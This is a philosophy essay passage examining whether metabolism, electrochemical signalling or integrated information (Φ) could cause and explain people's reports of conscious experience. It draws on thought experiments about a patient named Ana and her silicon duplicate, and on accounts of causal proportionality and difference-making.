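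In these cases, parts of metabolism may help cause Ana's report, but self-maintenance does not obviously do so. Suppose one of her neurons fires to clear harmful molecules. The next neuron responds to the glutamate it receives, and would respond identically if pressure on her foot had caused the spike. The spike's role in helping a cell survive makes no further difference to what she says. To count as M, self-maintenance would have to contribute something beyond the individual spikes and fields.

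Seth could answer that self-maintenance consists of such events, organized in the right way. He accepts that a finer-grained functional description might capture what is special about living matter, and says that life would still matter if it did. But then a machine with the same fine-grained organization would also have what matters. Seth could call the machine alive, and he would have no unconscious duplicate to explain.

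He also doubts that anyone could build a silicon duplicate of a person. Following earlier work by Godfrey-Smith, he argues that metabolic constraints, electromagnetic fields and fine details of timing would make a silicon brain differ from ours in both its internal workings and the behavior it produces. This weakens the argument from duplicates, but even if no machine will ever talk exactly as we do, a theorist whose M is metabolism would still have to meet the meta-problem challenge.

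### Changing the chemistry

One way to compare the candidates is to change each one in a living person and see whether the person's reports change. Fasting is a fairly clean test for metabolism. Over several weeks without food, the brain comes to rely mainly on ketones instead of glucose, and fasting people can still report where they feel pain. A severe shortage of oxygen or glucose makes people confused and eventually silent, but it also disrupts signalling, so it does not show that metabolism contributes to reports in any way other than by supporting signalling.

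Changes to signalling can affect reports much more selectively. When a dentist injects lidocaine, the drug blocks sodium channels in one nerve. The patient stops reporting pain from that tooth but still reports the taste of the mouthwash and the noise of the drill.

Drugs that act throughout the brain can also produce graded effects. The psychedelic drug psilocybin acts largely through the serotonin 2A receptor. In 2019, Madsen and colleagues gave different doses to eight volunteers and used brain scans to estimate how many of these receptors the drug had occupied. Volunteers with more occupied receptors rated their experiences as more intense. Eight people are too few to establish the exact relationship, but the finding fits the view that changes in chemical signalling alter what people report.

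General anaesthetics show why silence is a poor guide to whether someone is conscious. Sarasso and colleagues (2015) gave 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until they stopped responding. After waking, the propofol and xenon groups reported no experiences, while the ketamine group described vivid dreams. Only these later reports distinguished the groups, because all the volunteers had been equally silent under the drugs. The receptors that the drugs act on do not fully explain the difference, since xenon and ketamine both block the NMDA receptor for glutamate. The wider pattern of brain activity that each drug produces presumably also matters.

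Lane thinks anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate the fields in mitochondria. If he is right, some of the evidence from anaesthesia would favour metabolism. But disrupting mitochondria can also reduce the energy available for signalling, so an experimenter would have to change the fields without changing the energy supply to show that the fields themselves affect reports.

### Too many causes

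If M only has to cause reports in the systems that have it, too many things qualify. Without oxygen, Ana would have said nothing about her foot, so her report depends on her oxygen supply by Lewis's test. Her silicon duplicate says the same words without breathing, so oxygen is not necessary for reports of pain. But it causes them in systems that need it, which is all the footnote requires of M. Her heart and larynx pass the same test, and nobody thinks that any of these is the basis of consciousness.

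The challenge requires M to play a *central* role, so a biological theorist needs a principled way to exclude oxygen. One partial answer is that oxygen only sustains the process, but this does not exclude the larynx, which carries out the last step.

The best available answer is probably that differences in M should match differences in what people report. Chalmers does not propose this test, which draws on James Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2010). Woodward compares a radio's on/off switch with its tuning dial. Both affect what a listener hears, but only the dial selects among many programmes. Oxygen is like the switch, because changing Ana's supply within the normal range does not change what she reports, and if it falls far enough all her reports suffer together. Her neural signals are like the dial, because one pattern leads her to report a sharp pain in her foot and another a dull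 ache in her tooth.

This test excludes oxygen, but it doesn't exclude some other causes that closely match reports. Pressing harder on Ana's foot will usually make her report more pain, and the movements of her larynx match her words better than anything in her cortex does. To exclude these causes, the biological theorist has to look at a wider range of cases. For example, some people who have lost a foot still report pain in it, so their reports can vary without any pressure on the foot.

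The larynx fails in a similar way, because people can report an experience in writing or describe it later. In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues inject him with enough of a curare drug to paralyse him completely while they ventilated his lungs. After he recovered, he described what he had noticed while paralysed. His muscles had been still throughout, so they could not have matched the experiences he later reported.

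M should therefore match what people are disposed to report by any means, including later, and should do so even when the usual stimulus or muscles are missing. This argument points towards processes in the brain, as biological theorists want, but it does not single out one of them. The processes that register pain meet this requirement, and so do the introspective processes that turn a pain into a judgment about pain. A theorist would still have to say which of these is the basis of the experience.

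Block's candidate has a more serious problem. Ana's reports vary with the pattern of her neural signals, meaning which cells fire, when, and how strongly. But every signal that matters to her reports is electrochemical, whether she is in pain or admiring a sunset. So M easily passes the test if it is the signalling itself, but if M is the fact that the signalling is electrochemical, it cannot match differences among her reports, just as her oxygen supply cannot.

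The effects of drugs do not solve this problem. Lidocaine changes Ana's chemistry, but it changes her reports by stopping certain cells from firing, and switching off the corresponding chips would stop her duplicate from making the same complaint. A biological theorist can still insist that in Ana the pattern consists of ions crossing membranes, and that these ions, rather than an abstract pattern, move her tongue. The electrochemical process would then be a cause of her report, but this would not show that its being electrochemical helps explain what she says.

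## Integrated information theory: whether high integration causes reports

Electrochemical signalling lies on the path from Ana's foot to her words. Integrated information is harder to place on that path because it is a measure of how strongly the parts of a system constrain one another, rather than a substance or an event. Its calculation also covers many things the parts could do but may never do. This gives some support to Chalmers's doubt about whether high Φ causes reports even in systems that have it.

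### How to calculate integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out its current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from experience rather than the brain, and identify five features that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for its subject, is specific, is unified, has definite borders and has a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart of each feature. They hold that something exists physically if it can both undergo and produce effects, so the counterparts are all features of a system's causal powers. They call the step from features to counterparts an "inference to a good explanation", so someone could accept the five features and still question the counterparts.

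The calculation begins with a table of transition probabilities. For each state the system could be in, the table gives the probability of every possible next state. To fill it in, a researcher would have to put the system into each state, including states it never enters on its own, and see what follows.

Take two units, A and B, that copy each other. At every step, A takes the state that B just had, and B takes the state that A just had. Both are on now, so both will be on at the next step. To find how much the present state contributes to that outcome, one compares the outcome's probability given the present state, which is 1, with its average probability over all the states the pair could be in. This average is ¼, because only one of the four possible states leads to both units being on. If *s* is the present state and *s′* the next one, the formula is

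intrinsic information = p(*s′* | *s*) × log₂ [ p(*s′* | *s*) / p(*s′*) ],

which gives 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 for this pair. A matching calculation runs backwards from the present state to its cause.

Next, the system is cut into parts. Replacing A's signal to B with random noise cuts the connection from A to B. B then has an even chance of being on, so the probability of the outcome falls from 1 to ½, and the cut destroys log₂ 2 = 1 unit of information. The full calculation covers every way of dividing the system and finds the cut that makes the least difference, after adjusting for how many connections each cut could affect. This is done for both causes and effects, and the smaller result is called system integrated information, or φs. If some cut makes no difference, φs is zero, and the system does not count as a single thing under the theory.

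Overlapping sets of units can all have integrated information, but the theory treats only the set with the most as a possible basis of consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a small network of three somewhat random units, in which A is off and B and C are on. Integrated information, measured as φs, is 0.17 for A and B together, 0.13 for all three units, and 0.04 for A alone. A and B therefore form what the theory calls a complex, and C is part of their surroundings, even though the three units together are also integrated.

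In earlier versions of the theory, Φ measured what a cut destroys. Now φs measures that, and Φ is calculated after a complex has been found. Each subset of the complex's units contributes a "distinction" if it has a cause and an effect inside the complex that do not reduce to those of its parts. "Relations" exist where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap. Each distinction and relation has a value, and Φ is the sum of these values.

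The two measures, φs and Φ, can differ greatly. Six units that copy one another around a ring have a φs of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65. Albantakis and colleagues connected six units in a dense lattice and put them in the same state as the ring. The lattice had 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

The theory then identifies the experience with this structure of distinctions and relations. How the structure is arranged determines what the experience is like, and Φ measures how much experience there is. Because of this identity, the theory's defenders need no further argument that the structure's effects are also effects of the experience.

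Nobody can carry out the full calculation for a brain, because it has far too many possible divisions. Proponents rely on anatomy instead, and expect the main complex to lie mostly towards the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense lattices. They expect it to exclude both the cerebellum, whose loss does not directly cause a loss of consciousness, and the loops that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus. Albantakis and colleagues accept that those loops are critical for many cognitive functions. Their view therefore implies that some circuits people need for thinking and acting contribute nothing directly to experience.

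### Duplicates with little Φ

Albantakis and colleagues compare three counters that each open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. Each counter has three on–off units and goes through a matching cycle of eight internal states. The counters differ only in how their units interact. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another has a Φ of 3.64, although φs is 2 for both. In the third, signals run from one unit to the other two and never return. Its φs is zero, so it splits into three tiny complexes instead of forming one.

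Researchers already knew that feed-forward systems, which lack such return connections, could copy the behaviour of integrated ones. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the 2014 statement of the theory, includes an integrated network and a feed-forward one that matches its behaviour for at least four time steps. The feed-forward network has extra units that pass earlier states along a chain, so it has memory without feedback. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, discuss feed-forward systems that match an integrated system's internal states as well as its behaviour. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, raises the critics' worry about testability for theories based on causal structure in general.

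*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) analyses pairs of systems built from simple logic units. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out in order, and it simulates the other system exactly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes one example, a 117-unit computer that reproduces the output of a small system called PQRS but whose units are arranged in a more feed-forward way.

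Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if the theory is true, two systems can be functionally equivalent and still differ in experience. They find that this holds whichever function the simulated system performs, because Φ is a property of the hardware. A computer that simulates a densely connected network does not acquire the network's connections, since its own parts still fetch and execute one instruction after another. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) similarly argues that a physical computer would probably divide into many separate parts whatever software it ran.

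These results are calculations within the theory, so they show what it implies about computers but do not test whether it is right. The simulated systems were also tiny. Findlay and colleagues cautiously extend the conclusion to people, saying that a computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without having our experience.

The theory's unconscious duplicate is therefore different from the silicon Ana of earlier examples. If we replaced each of her neurons with a chip that affected its neighbours just as the neuron had, the table of transition probabilities would stay the same, and so would Φ. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would be conscious. However, the theory also requires each unit to be integrated within itself, so a chip with a small feed-forward computer inside might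 not qualify as a unit. The clearest problem case is an ordinary computer that simulates Ana's brain and speaks through a loudspeaker. It complains about its foot exactly as she does, but the theory implies that it has almost no experience.

Tononi and Koch compare consciousness to mass. A computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, because the simulated star has no real mass. They argue that a simulated brain likewise lacks the real causal power that consciousness requires. The analogy works less well for reports. A real star's mass holds planets in orbit, which the simulation cannot do, so we can tell that mass makes a difference. Ana's simulation, however, makes the same sounds in the room as she would. If Φ is like mass, it is puzzling that its absence does not change what anyone hears.

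The realizationist reply would remove the puzzle if Φ does produce the sound in Ana, even though something else produces it in the computer.

### The same firing with a different Φ

Φ measures only the effects that a complex has on itself. Ana's report is an effect on her throat and mouth, which lie outside the complex, so it doesn't contribute to Φ. A complex with no outgoing connections could have a very high Φ and never report anything.

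That alone would not stop Φ from causing reports. We can define the pressure in an engine's cylinders without mentioning the wheels, and the pressure still drives the car. But an engineer can trace the force from the gas through the piston to the wheels, and can show that more pressure makes the car accelerate faster. It is difficult to say what the corresponding path would be for Φ.

The difficulty arises largely because the calculation includes states the pair could be in, as well as the state it is in. Suppose someone replaces A and B with two units that turn on at every step, whatever signals they receive. Both are on now and will be on next, just as before, but every possible state of the new pair leads to the same outcome. The outcome's average probability is therefore 1, and the intrinsic information is log₂ 1 = 0. The original pair had some integrated information and the new pair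 has none, although they go through the same states. Either pair would send the same signals to a third unit.

Φ depends on things that do not happen, but this does not by itself show that it has no effects, because Lewis's test for causes depends on such things too. However, Lewis asks only what would have happened to the report without its supposed cause, whereas the calculation of Φ gives equal weight to every state the complex could be in. To test whether a report depends on Φ, one should change Φ while keeping the actual firing the same, and see whether the report changes.

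One such case is the theory's distinction between inactive neurons, which are silent but could fire, and inactivated neurons, which cannot fire. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of five units. When unit E is on, the network forms a complex with 23 distinctions and a Φ of 22.26. If E is off but still working, Φ is somewhat lower. If E cannot turn on, it drops out of the complex, which shrinks to four units with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35.

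E has the same immediate influence on the other four units whether it is working but off or stuck off, so each of them has the same chance of being on at the next step. Their behavior can differ only later, if a working E would have turned on.

Albantakis and colleagues conclude from this distinction that an inactive neuron contributes to a different experience than an active one would, while an inactivated neuron contributes to none. They think that a complex in working order could support an experience even if all its neurons were silent. The experience might be of empty space, or the feeling of "pure presence" that some meditators describe. Disabling those neurons would eliminate the experience.

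Imagine Ana is looking at a clear sky and says she sees nothing but blue. Many neurons that would respond to a bird or a cloud stay silent. Suppose a very selective drug had prevented only these neurons from firing for those few seconds. They would have been silent anyway, so all her other neurons would have fired in the same way, and she would have said the same words. She would also have formed the same memory and given the same description an hour later. But if integrated information theory is right, her experience while she spoke would have been different, and perhaps much poorer.

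Ana's case is worse for a realizationist than the case of the computer. Block's hydraulic computer stops if you drain its fluid without replacing it. The drug removes a great deal of Ana's Φ without replacing it, and her report stays the same. So in this respect Φ is more like the colour of the wires than like the fluid.

The drug would change what Ana was disposed to say, as a defender of the theory could point out. If a bird had flown past, she would have failed to mention it, so the working neurons matter to what she can report. But no bird came, and the theory implies that her experience of the empty sky was already different. She had no disposition to report that difference by any means, then or later. An actual drug would probably disturb other cells and the timing of their signals, so the experiment would be hard to run. The problem comes from the definition of Φ, though, and would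 remain even if the experiment were impossible.

Chalmers also sees no clear reason why a system with strongly integrated senses should be more likely to make these reports than one with weakly integrated senses. Two of the coin counters differ nearly sixfold in Φ, but this makes no difference to when the gate opens. Different machines could reach the same result by different means, so this comparison counts less against the realizationist than the one within Ana's own brain.

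Perhaps high Φ and the ability to report occur together in brains because the same wiring supports both. To say that a flash and a bang happened at once, Ana needs neurons that respond to both, which requires connections from her visual and auditory areas to converge somewhere. Dense, converging connections among specialized neurons also tend to produce high Φ. This would explain why high Φ was a useful sign that a creature could report such things, even though the converging connections, rather than Φ, would cause the reports. A feed-forward system can have converging connections too.

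### The integrated whole as the cause

Proponents of the theory reject the question of whether Φ adds something to what the neurons do, because they think a person's neurons are not the true causes of what she says. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) develops this position in discussing free will, but the argument applies just as well to reports. It has four main steps.

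1. To exist physically is to have causal power.
2. Where sets of units overlap, only the one with the most integrated causal power exists in its own right. Each unit's power can count towards only one such thing.
3. In someone who is awake, the main complex in the cortex has this status, and its full causal structure is her experience.
4. Only what exists can cause. So the experience causes her actions, and the neurons that make up the complex do not cause them as well.

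If this is right, it answers a well-known worry about mental causation. Philosophers often argue that neurons already suffice to produce every movement, which leaves nothing for experience to cause. According to Tononi and colleagues, the complex contains no separate neurons that could compete with the experience as causes, because their causal power already belongs to the experience. They conclude that "we—not our neurons or atoms—are the cause of our willed actions".

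The argument also gives proponents a reply about unrealized states. A power concerns what would happen in circumstances that may not arise. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water. Tononi and colleagues think that things consist entirely of such powers, and they write that "the actual is the potential". On this view, the structure that Φ measures is the set of powers that the units have over one another, and anyone who asked how those powers could cause anything would be misunderstanding what a power is.

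This reply has some force, because Φ is not something separate from the neurons that would have to act on them. But a thing can have many powers, and only some of them matter to a given effect. A key can conduct electricity and sink in water, but neither power explains how it opens a door. Similarly, Ana's complex has powers over itself in every state it could be in, but it remains an open question whether having so many powers, so highly integrated, explains why she says that her foot hurts.

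Answering that requires an account of what caused what on a particular occasion. Albantakis, Marshall, Hoel and Tononi developed one in *What Caused What?* (2019), using methods close to those behind Φ. They start from a change that actually happened and consider different sets of earlier units as its possible causes. Part of their calculation measures how much a set's state raised the probability of a later event. For example, a relay might turn on only if both of its inputs are on. The probability that it turns on is 1 if both inputs are on and ¼ if they could be in any state, so together they make a difference of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If only one input is known to be on, the probability is ½, a difference of 1 bit. The pair therefore contributes 1 bit more than either input alone.

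A matching calculation runs from the event back to the states that preceded it. The actual cause is the set of units with the strongest irreducible link to the event, meaning a link that does not reduce to links between the event and the set's separate parts.

This measure can apply to a report produced outside the main complex. Proponents place the complex mostly in the back of the cortex, while the motor areas, brainstem and larynx that produce Ana's words lie elsewhere. Tononi and colleagues also suggest that groups of neurons in some prefrontal areas form only tiny complexes, which they call "ontological dust". But the measure applies to any set of units in a causal network, so it could trace a link from the back of her cortex, through these tiny complexes, to the muscles of her mouth.

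The measure does not guarantee that the whole complex will be the cause. If a motor neuron fires, the best candidate one step earlier is probably the small group of cells that sent it signals. Working back several more steps might lead to the posterior cortex, but perhaps to only a fraction of the neurons there. The calculation also does not require the cause to have high Φ. Someone could apply it to the computer that simulates Ana and find the cause of the words "my foot hurts" among its memory cells and logic gates.

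Proponents can use the measure to respond to the clear-sky example. Ana's working neurons could have fired, so by this measure their silence can help cause her to say that she sees nothing but blue. Neurons that a drug has disabled could not have fired, so their silence causes nothing. The same words would then have partly different causes in the two cases, much as they do in Ana and her computer simulation. But this difference depends on whether each neuron could fire, not on whether it belongs to an integrated whole, because neurons in a feed-forward network could also be silent but able to fire.

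The claim that the integrated whole is the true cause therefore depends on the theory's account of existence. On this account, Tononi and colleagues argue, rocks, stars and human bodies exist only from the point of view of some conscious observer, not in their own right, and a computer simulating a brain "would not genuinely exist nor cause". It seems to follow that the short circuit in Mackie's example did not genuinely cause the house fire either, because nothing about it would make it a large complex.

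Someone can use the word "cause" in this way, but the meta-problem challenge can then be restated in terms of explanation. An engineer can explain how the computer came to say that its foot hurts, and a neuroscientist could in principle explain Ana's words in the same way, by describing which neurons fired and what their signals did. The challenge is to say what part M plays in that explanation. If her neurons turn out not to exist in their own right, we might have to describe the cause of her words differently, but we would still not know what high Φ contributed to them.

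The argument's third step also assumes that integrated information is the basis of consciousness, but critics who raise the meta-problem challenge doubt this. The assumption would be acceptable if other evidence for the theory were strong enough. Proponents cite the cerebellum, and studies in which parts of the cortex stop affecting one another effectively when people lose consciousness under anaesthesia. These findings support some link between consciousness and interaction within the cortex, but they give much less support to the claim that only intrinsic entities can cause anything.

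A defender of integrated information theory could adopt a more ordinary view of causation. Mindt (2019), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, recommends an interventionist view, which he developed with Matthew Baxendale. On this view, roughly, one thing causes another if some way of changing the first would thereby change the second. Mindt thinks the theory can then avoid the worry that experience causes nothing because neurons already produce all its supposed effects.

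Interventionism fits the meta-problem challenge well because it requires the kind of difference that an experimenter could look for. For the same reason, it makes the clear-sky case hard to dismiss, since the intervention in that case changes Φ but not the report. An anaesthetic changes both Φ and what people report, but it also changes which neurons fire, and this could explain the reports without Φ. To show that integration itself causes reports, a defender would need a case in which changing integration alters someone's report in a way that the changes in firing do not already explain. Such a case is hard to imagine, because a change in Φ can affect the muscles only through some neuron's firing.

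### An illusionist version

Another option is to combine the theory with illusionism, as Kelvin McQueen did in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory* (2019). The combined theory might use strong illusionism, which denies that phenomenal consciousness exists, or what Chalmers calls weak illusionism, which says it exists but lacks some of the features it seems to have, such as being non-physical.

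A strong illusionist does not have to find the basis of real experience, so she escapes the meta-problem challenge in its original form. She also does not have to accept that a small lattice of logic gates has real experience just because its Φ is high. She could hold that integrated information is the property of the brain that introspection mistakes for phenomenal consciousness. She would then have to explain why experience seems to have the five features that Albantakis and colleagues treat as certain.

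This makes it even more important to connect Φ with reports. Illusionists must explain why we seem to have phenomenal consciousness if we do not, which Chalmers calls the illusion problem. If Φ is what introspection misrepresents, introspection must respond to it somehow. In the clear-sky case it cannot, because the neurons involved in introspection would receive the same signals whether Ana's silent neurons were working or disabled. Disabling them would make her Φ much lower, but she would be just as convinced that her experience was rich and unified.

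An illusionist could say instead that introspection uses a simple model that represents the mind as unified and definite, whatever the value of Φ. This model might explain why people describe their experience as they do, but then the theorist would have little reason to mention integrated information.

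## Whether the mechanism or the structure it carries explains the reports

A functionalist can accept nearly everything in the realizationist reply and still think it fails. Ana's neurons cause her to say that her foot hurts, and chips could have caused the same words. But Chalmers expects M to play a central role in explaining our judgments about consciousness, and not every cause does that. If neurons and chips yield the same reports whenever they carry the same structure, the structure seems to explain the reports, and M is just what carries it in Ana.

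Chalmers shares the worry. He writes that even if realizationism is true, consciousness might not play a "central enough role", because the structure of the processes seems to explain our intuitions without it. He has a related doubt about quantum theories that tie consciousness to the collapse of a wave function, the event that selects one of several possible outcomes. Someone who says "I am conscious" in the selected outcome arguably also says it in many of the others. If so, her words may have an explanation that is complete before the collapse.

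### Sophie the pigeon

In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a condition on causes that makes the objection more precise. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie is trained to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but the exact shade made no difference, since she would have pecked at a crimson target too. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks it is at least better to cite the red as the cause. He also makes the stronger claim that the red, not the scarlet, caused the pecking.

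Yablo calls a cause proportional if the effect required all of it and needed nothing more. He spells this out in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* using the idea of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet. Yablo then says that *c* causes *e* only if

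- nothing that *c* includes screens *c* off from *e*, and
- *c* screens off from *e* anything that includes *c*.

Scarlet fails the first condition because it includes red, in the sense that nothing can be scarlet without being red. Red meets both conditions. It screens off all its shades, and the mere fact that the target was coloured does not screen off its being red, because Sophie would have ignored a blue target.

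Yablo wanted to defend mental causes against neural ones. He would still have winced if his pain had depended on a somewhat different brain state, so he thinks the pain is a better candidate for the cause of his wincing than the brain state. A functionalist can use the same argument against any theory that locates consciousness in the realizer. Red stands for the structure, the pattern of which parts affect which and what state each is in, and scarlet stands for that structure as carried out by M. (Scarlet cannot stand for M alone, because everything scarlet is red, but living tissue can lack the structure.) Ana would have said the same thing if the structure had been present without M. The structure therefore screens off its realization in M, and by Yablo's condition only the structure caused her report.

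The table shows what happens to the report "my foot hurts" if someone changes the structure, the material or both.

| | Same structure | Different structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Living tissue** | Ana says that her foot hurts. | Her report changes or stops, for instance if a drug keeps the nerve from her foot from firing. |
| **Silicon** | The duplicate says that its foot hurts. | Its report changes or stops, for instance if someone switches off the matching chips. |

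Changing only the material leaves the report as it was, while changing the structure can alter it in either material.

The duplicate in the bottom row speaks as Ana does because philosophers define it that way, and nobody has tested this by experiment. If some feature of living tissue affects what Ana says, the description of her functional organization has to include that effect, and a duplicate has to contain something else that produces it. So the table shows that we can describe whatever her tissue contributes to her words as part of the structure, not that her tissue contributes nothing.

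This is still awkward for a biological theorist. Once the description of the structure includes everything the tissue does to help produce her reports, M adds only the fact that living tissue does it, which by definition makes no difference to what she says.

For integrated information theory, the rows should compare Ana's network of neurons with an ordinary computer that simulates it, because a duplicate with a chip in place of each neuron could have the same Φ as Ana. "Structure" then means the computation that both carry out, not the physical causal structure that Φ measures. The pattern in the table does not change.

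### When a structure excludes its realizer

As *Crimson brain, red mind* argues, physical realizers are not related to mental states as shades are to colours. The same spot cannot be two shades of red at once, but a person could have two realizers of one mental state at once. For example, a bank of chips could work in step with Ana's neurons, so that both carried the same structure. The functionalist therefore has reason to want a version of the argument that does not compare M to a shade.

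List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, provide one. They are responding to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that if a neural state is sufficient for an action, then no distinct state that depends on it can cause the action as well. Kim's principle would suit a realizationist, since Ana's neurons would do all the causal work and the structure they carry would do none. But List and Menzies argue that being sufficient for an effect is different from causing it. On their account, a cause has to make a difference, which requires two things:

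1. in the closest possible situations where the cause is present, the effect is present;
2. in the closest possible situations where the cause is absent, the effect is absent.

They give the example of a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference to her recovery. Taking exactly 150 mg did not, because 200 mg would also have cured her, and neither did taking more than 50 mg, because 100 mg would not have cured her.

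List and Menzies take their main example from the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and his colleagues, who recorded from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time. The program relied on average firing rates, and many different sequences of spikes can produce the same average. If a monkey's neurons had not fired in that exact sequence, they would probably have fired in another that encoded the same intention, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, rather than the particular sequence, caused the movement.

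They call a causal relation realization-insensitive if the effect would still occur under some small changes in how the cause is realized. In these cases, the higher-level cause excludes its realizer. A realizer can also exclude the higher-level state. If Sophie's trainer had taught her to peck only at crimson, the target's being crimson would have caused her to peck at it, and its being red would not. If any small change to the realizer would prevent the effect, the higher-level state and its realizer can both be causes.

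On this account, the exact movements of the ions in Ana's neurons did not cause her words, because she would have said the same words if a few sodium ions had entered through different channels. But biological theorists do not claim that consciousness depends on those exact movements. Block's candidate is electrochemical signalling in general. As with Lewis's test, in the closest situation without it, Ana's neurons send no signals and she says nothing. Electrochemical signalling therefore passes both of List and Menzies's conditions, as does the structure it carries, and neither excludes the other.

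A functionalist could reply that context determines which situations count as closest, as List and Menzies allow. If we ask why Ana spoke rather than staying silent, the relevant alternative is a brain that sends no signals. But to find out what difference it makes that her brain is alive, we have to compare it with something with the same structure that is not alive, so the duplicate is relevant however remote it is. The account does not settle which question matters for a theory of consciousness.

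Φ is more vulnerable, because people can lose some of it without unusual surgery. If disabling neurons that were going to stay silent anyway would lower Ana's Φ without affecting her words, then her exact level of Φ made no difference to what she said. A defender of the theory might claim only that *high* Φ causes reports. On this theory, people most commonly lose high Φ by falling into a dreamless sleep, during which they report nothing. So high Φ might pass List and Menzies's test.

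Passing the test would not show much, however. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of work on these questions, describes a problem case from the philosopher Verónica Gómez Sánchez. Because of its size and shape, a coin makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. It would probably have made a different sound if it had been worth a different amount, since coins of different values tend to differ in size and shape. But the coin's value does nothing to produce the sound. Similarly, if the brain's wiring is responsible for both high Φ and our reports, the reports could vary with Φ even though high Φ does nothing to produce them.

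Philosophers have also criticized the account itself. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks List and Menzies make too much depend on whether a causal relation is sensitive to how the cause is realized. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, proposes a replacement, closer to Yablo's approach, that still allows the higher-level properties studied by sciences such as psychology to be causes.

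Kim would reject the account's starting point, because by causation he means one thing producing another. A realizationist might like this, since ions seem able to push things around and patterns don't. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained clearly what production is. It can't just be a reliable guarantee of the effect. Taking a contraceptive pill guarantees that a man will not get pregnant, but it isn't the reason he doesn't. Even a better explanation of production would show only that M is a cause of Ana's report. The functionalist already grants this, but denies that M explains what she said.

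### Useful explanations and true causes

A realizationist could accept that red is the better answer to why Sophie pecked but deny that this shows what caused her to peck. The survey distinguishes readings of proportionality by whether it affects the truth of a causal claim, how much the claim explains, or only whether the claim is suitable to say in conversation. Bontly defended the conversational reading in 2005, and one of his examples is the death of Socrates. Another poison would also have killed Socrates, so "drinking poison" is more proportional to his death than "drinking hemlock", but it is plainly true that drinking the hemlock killed him. Similarly, Ana's neurons could be the cause of her report even if chips would also have produced it.

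Backup causes also count against the strong reading. The firing of Ana's neurons clearly caused her report, but it was not proportional to the report, because the standby chip would have made her speak even if the neurons had not fired.

Another problem is that the preference for generality has no obvious stopping point. The survey lists Shapiro and Sober's *Against Proportionality* (2012) among several works that raise this objection. Sophie would also have pecked if someone had offered her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. The most proportional cause of her pecking would then be the presence of a red target *or* food *or* a tickle *or* an electric current, which is a bizarre answer.

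The functionalist's structure faces the same difficulty. The organization of Ana's individual neurons is far more specific than it had to be to produce the words "my foot hurts". A differently wired brain could have produced them, as could a loudspeaker playing a recording. If we should always prefer the more general cause, we should prefer "some process or other that ends in those words" to the structure, and that explains nothing. The functionalist can answer that we want to explain everything Ana is disposed to say, and a recording could not answer a follow-up question. This is a good answer, but a realizationist may dispute its judgment about what needs explaining.

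Several philosophers, including Michael Strevens, would limit how general a cause can be by asking whether its instances bring about the effect in similar ways. If Sophie's brain processed dark shades and other shades very differently, it might be reasonable to say that she pecked because the target was dark red, even though a pale red would also have made her peck. A biological theorist could try to argue that neurons and chips likewise produce reports in different ways. But in a duplicate of Ana with one chip per neuron, each step in Ana has a counterpart, so grouping neurons and chips together does not seem artificial.

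The comparison with an ordinary computer is better for integrated information theory. The computer reaches Ana's words by fetching and carrying out stored instructions, which is nothing like what her neurons do, so a defender of the theory could reasonably treat the two as different kinds of cause. But this would be a reason to cite how Ana's neurons are connected rather than how much Φ those connections happen to produce.

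If the causal claims do not compete, M can still be a cause. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that there are counterexamples to every account on which a mental state and its physical realizer compete, and prefers accounts on which both can cause an action. On such an account, the structure would not prevent Ana's neurons from causing her report.

But this does not give M a central role. Chalmers's demand concerns both explaining our judgments and bringing them about, and the realizationist has dealt only with the second. If proportionality measures how well a cause explains, then M explains our judgments poorly. The realizationist could reply that a good explanation depends on what one wants to know. A dentist choosing an anaesthetic cares about sodium channels, just as a coroner cares which poison Socrates drank. But people who raise the meta-problem challenge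 want to understand why our judgments reflect the character of our experience. For that purpose, it helps to know which of Ana's cells fired, but not that they were alive.

### Beliefs that contain experience

The argument so far has assumed that Ana and her duplicate do the same thing when they say their feet hurt. Chalmers thinks their beliefs might differ. Since 2003, he has defended the view that consciousness partly constitutes our beliefs about it. On this view, when Ana attends to her pain and believes that she is feeling *this*, the pain is part of the belief, roughly as a quoted word is part of the sentence that quotes it. If her duplicate feels nothing, it cannot have this belief. At most, it can make what Chalmers calls a quasi-phenomenal judgment, which is not specifically about consciousness. For example, it might judge that it has special first-person knowledge of something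 that is hard to explain in physical terms.

If this is right and M constitutes Ana's pain, then the structure she shares with her duplicate explains only what they have in common, so it cannot fully explain a belief that the duplicate lacks. That belief requires M, because without M there would be no pain for it to contain.

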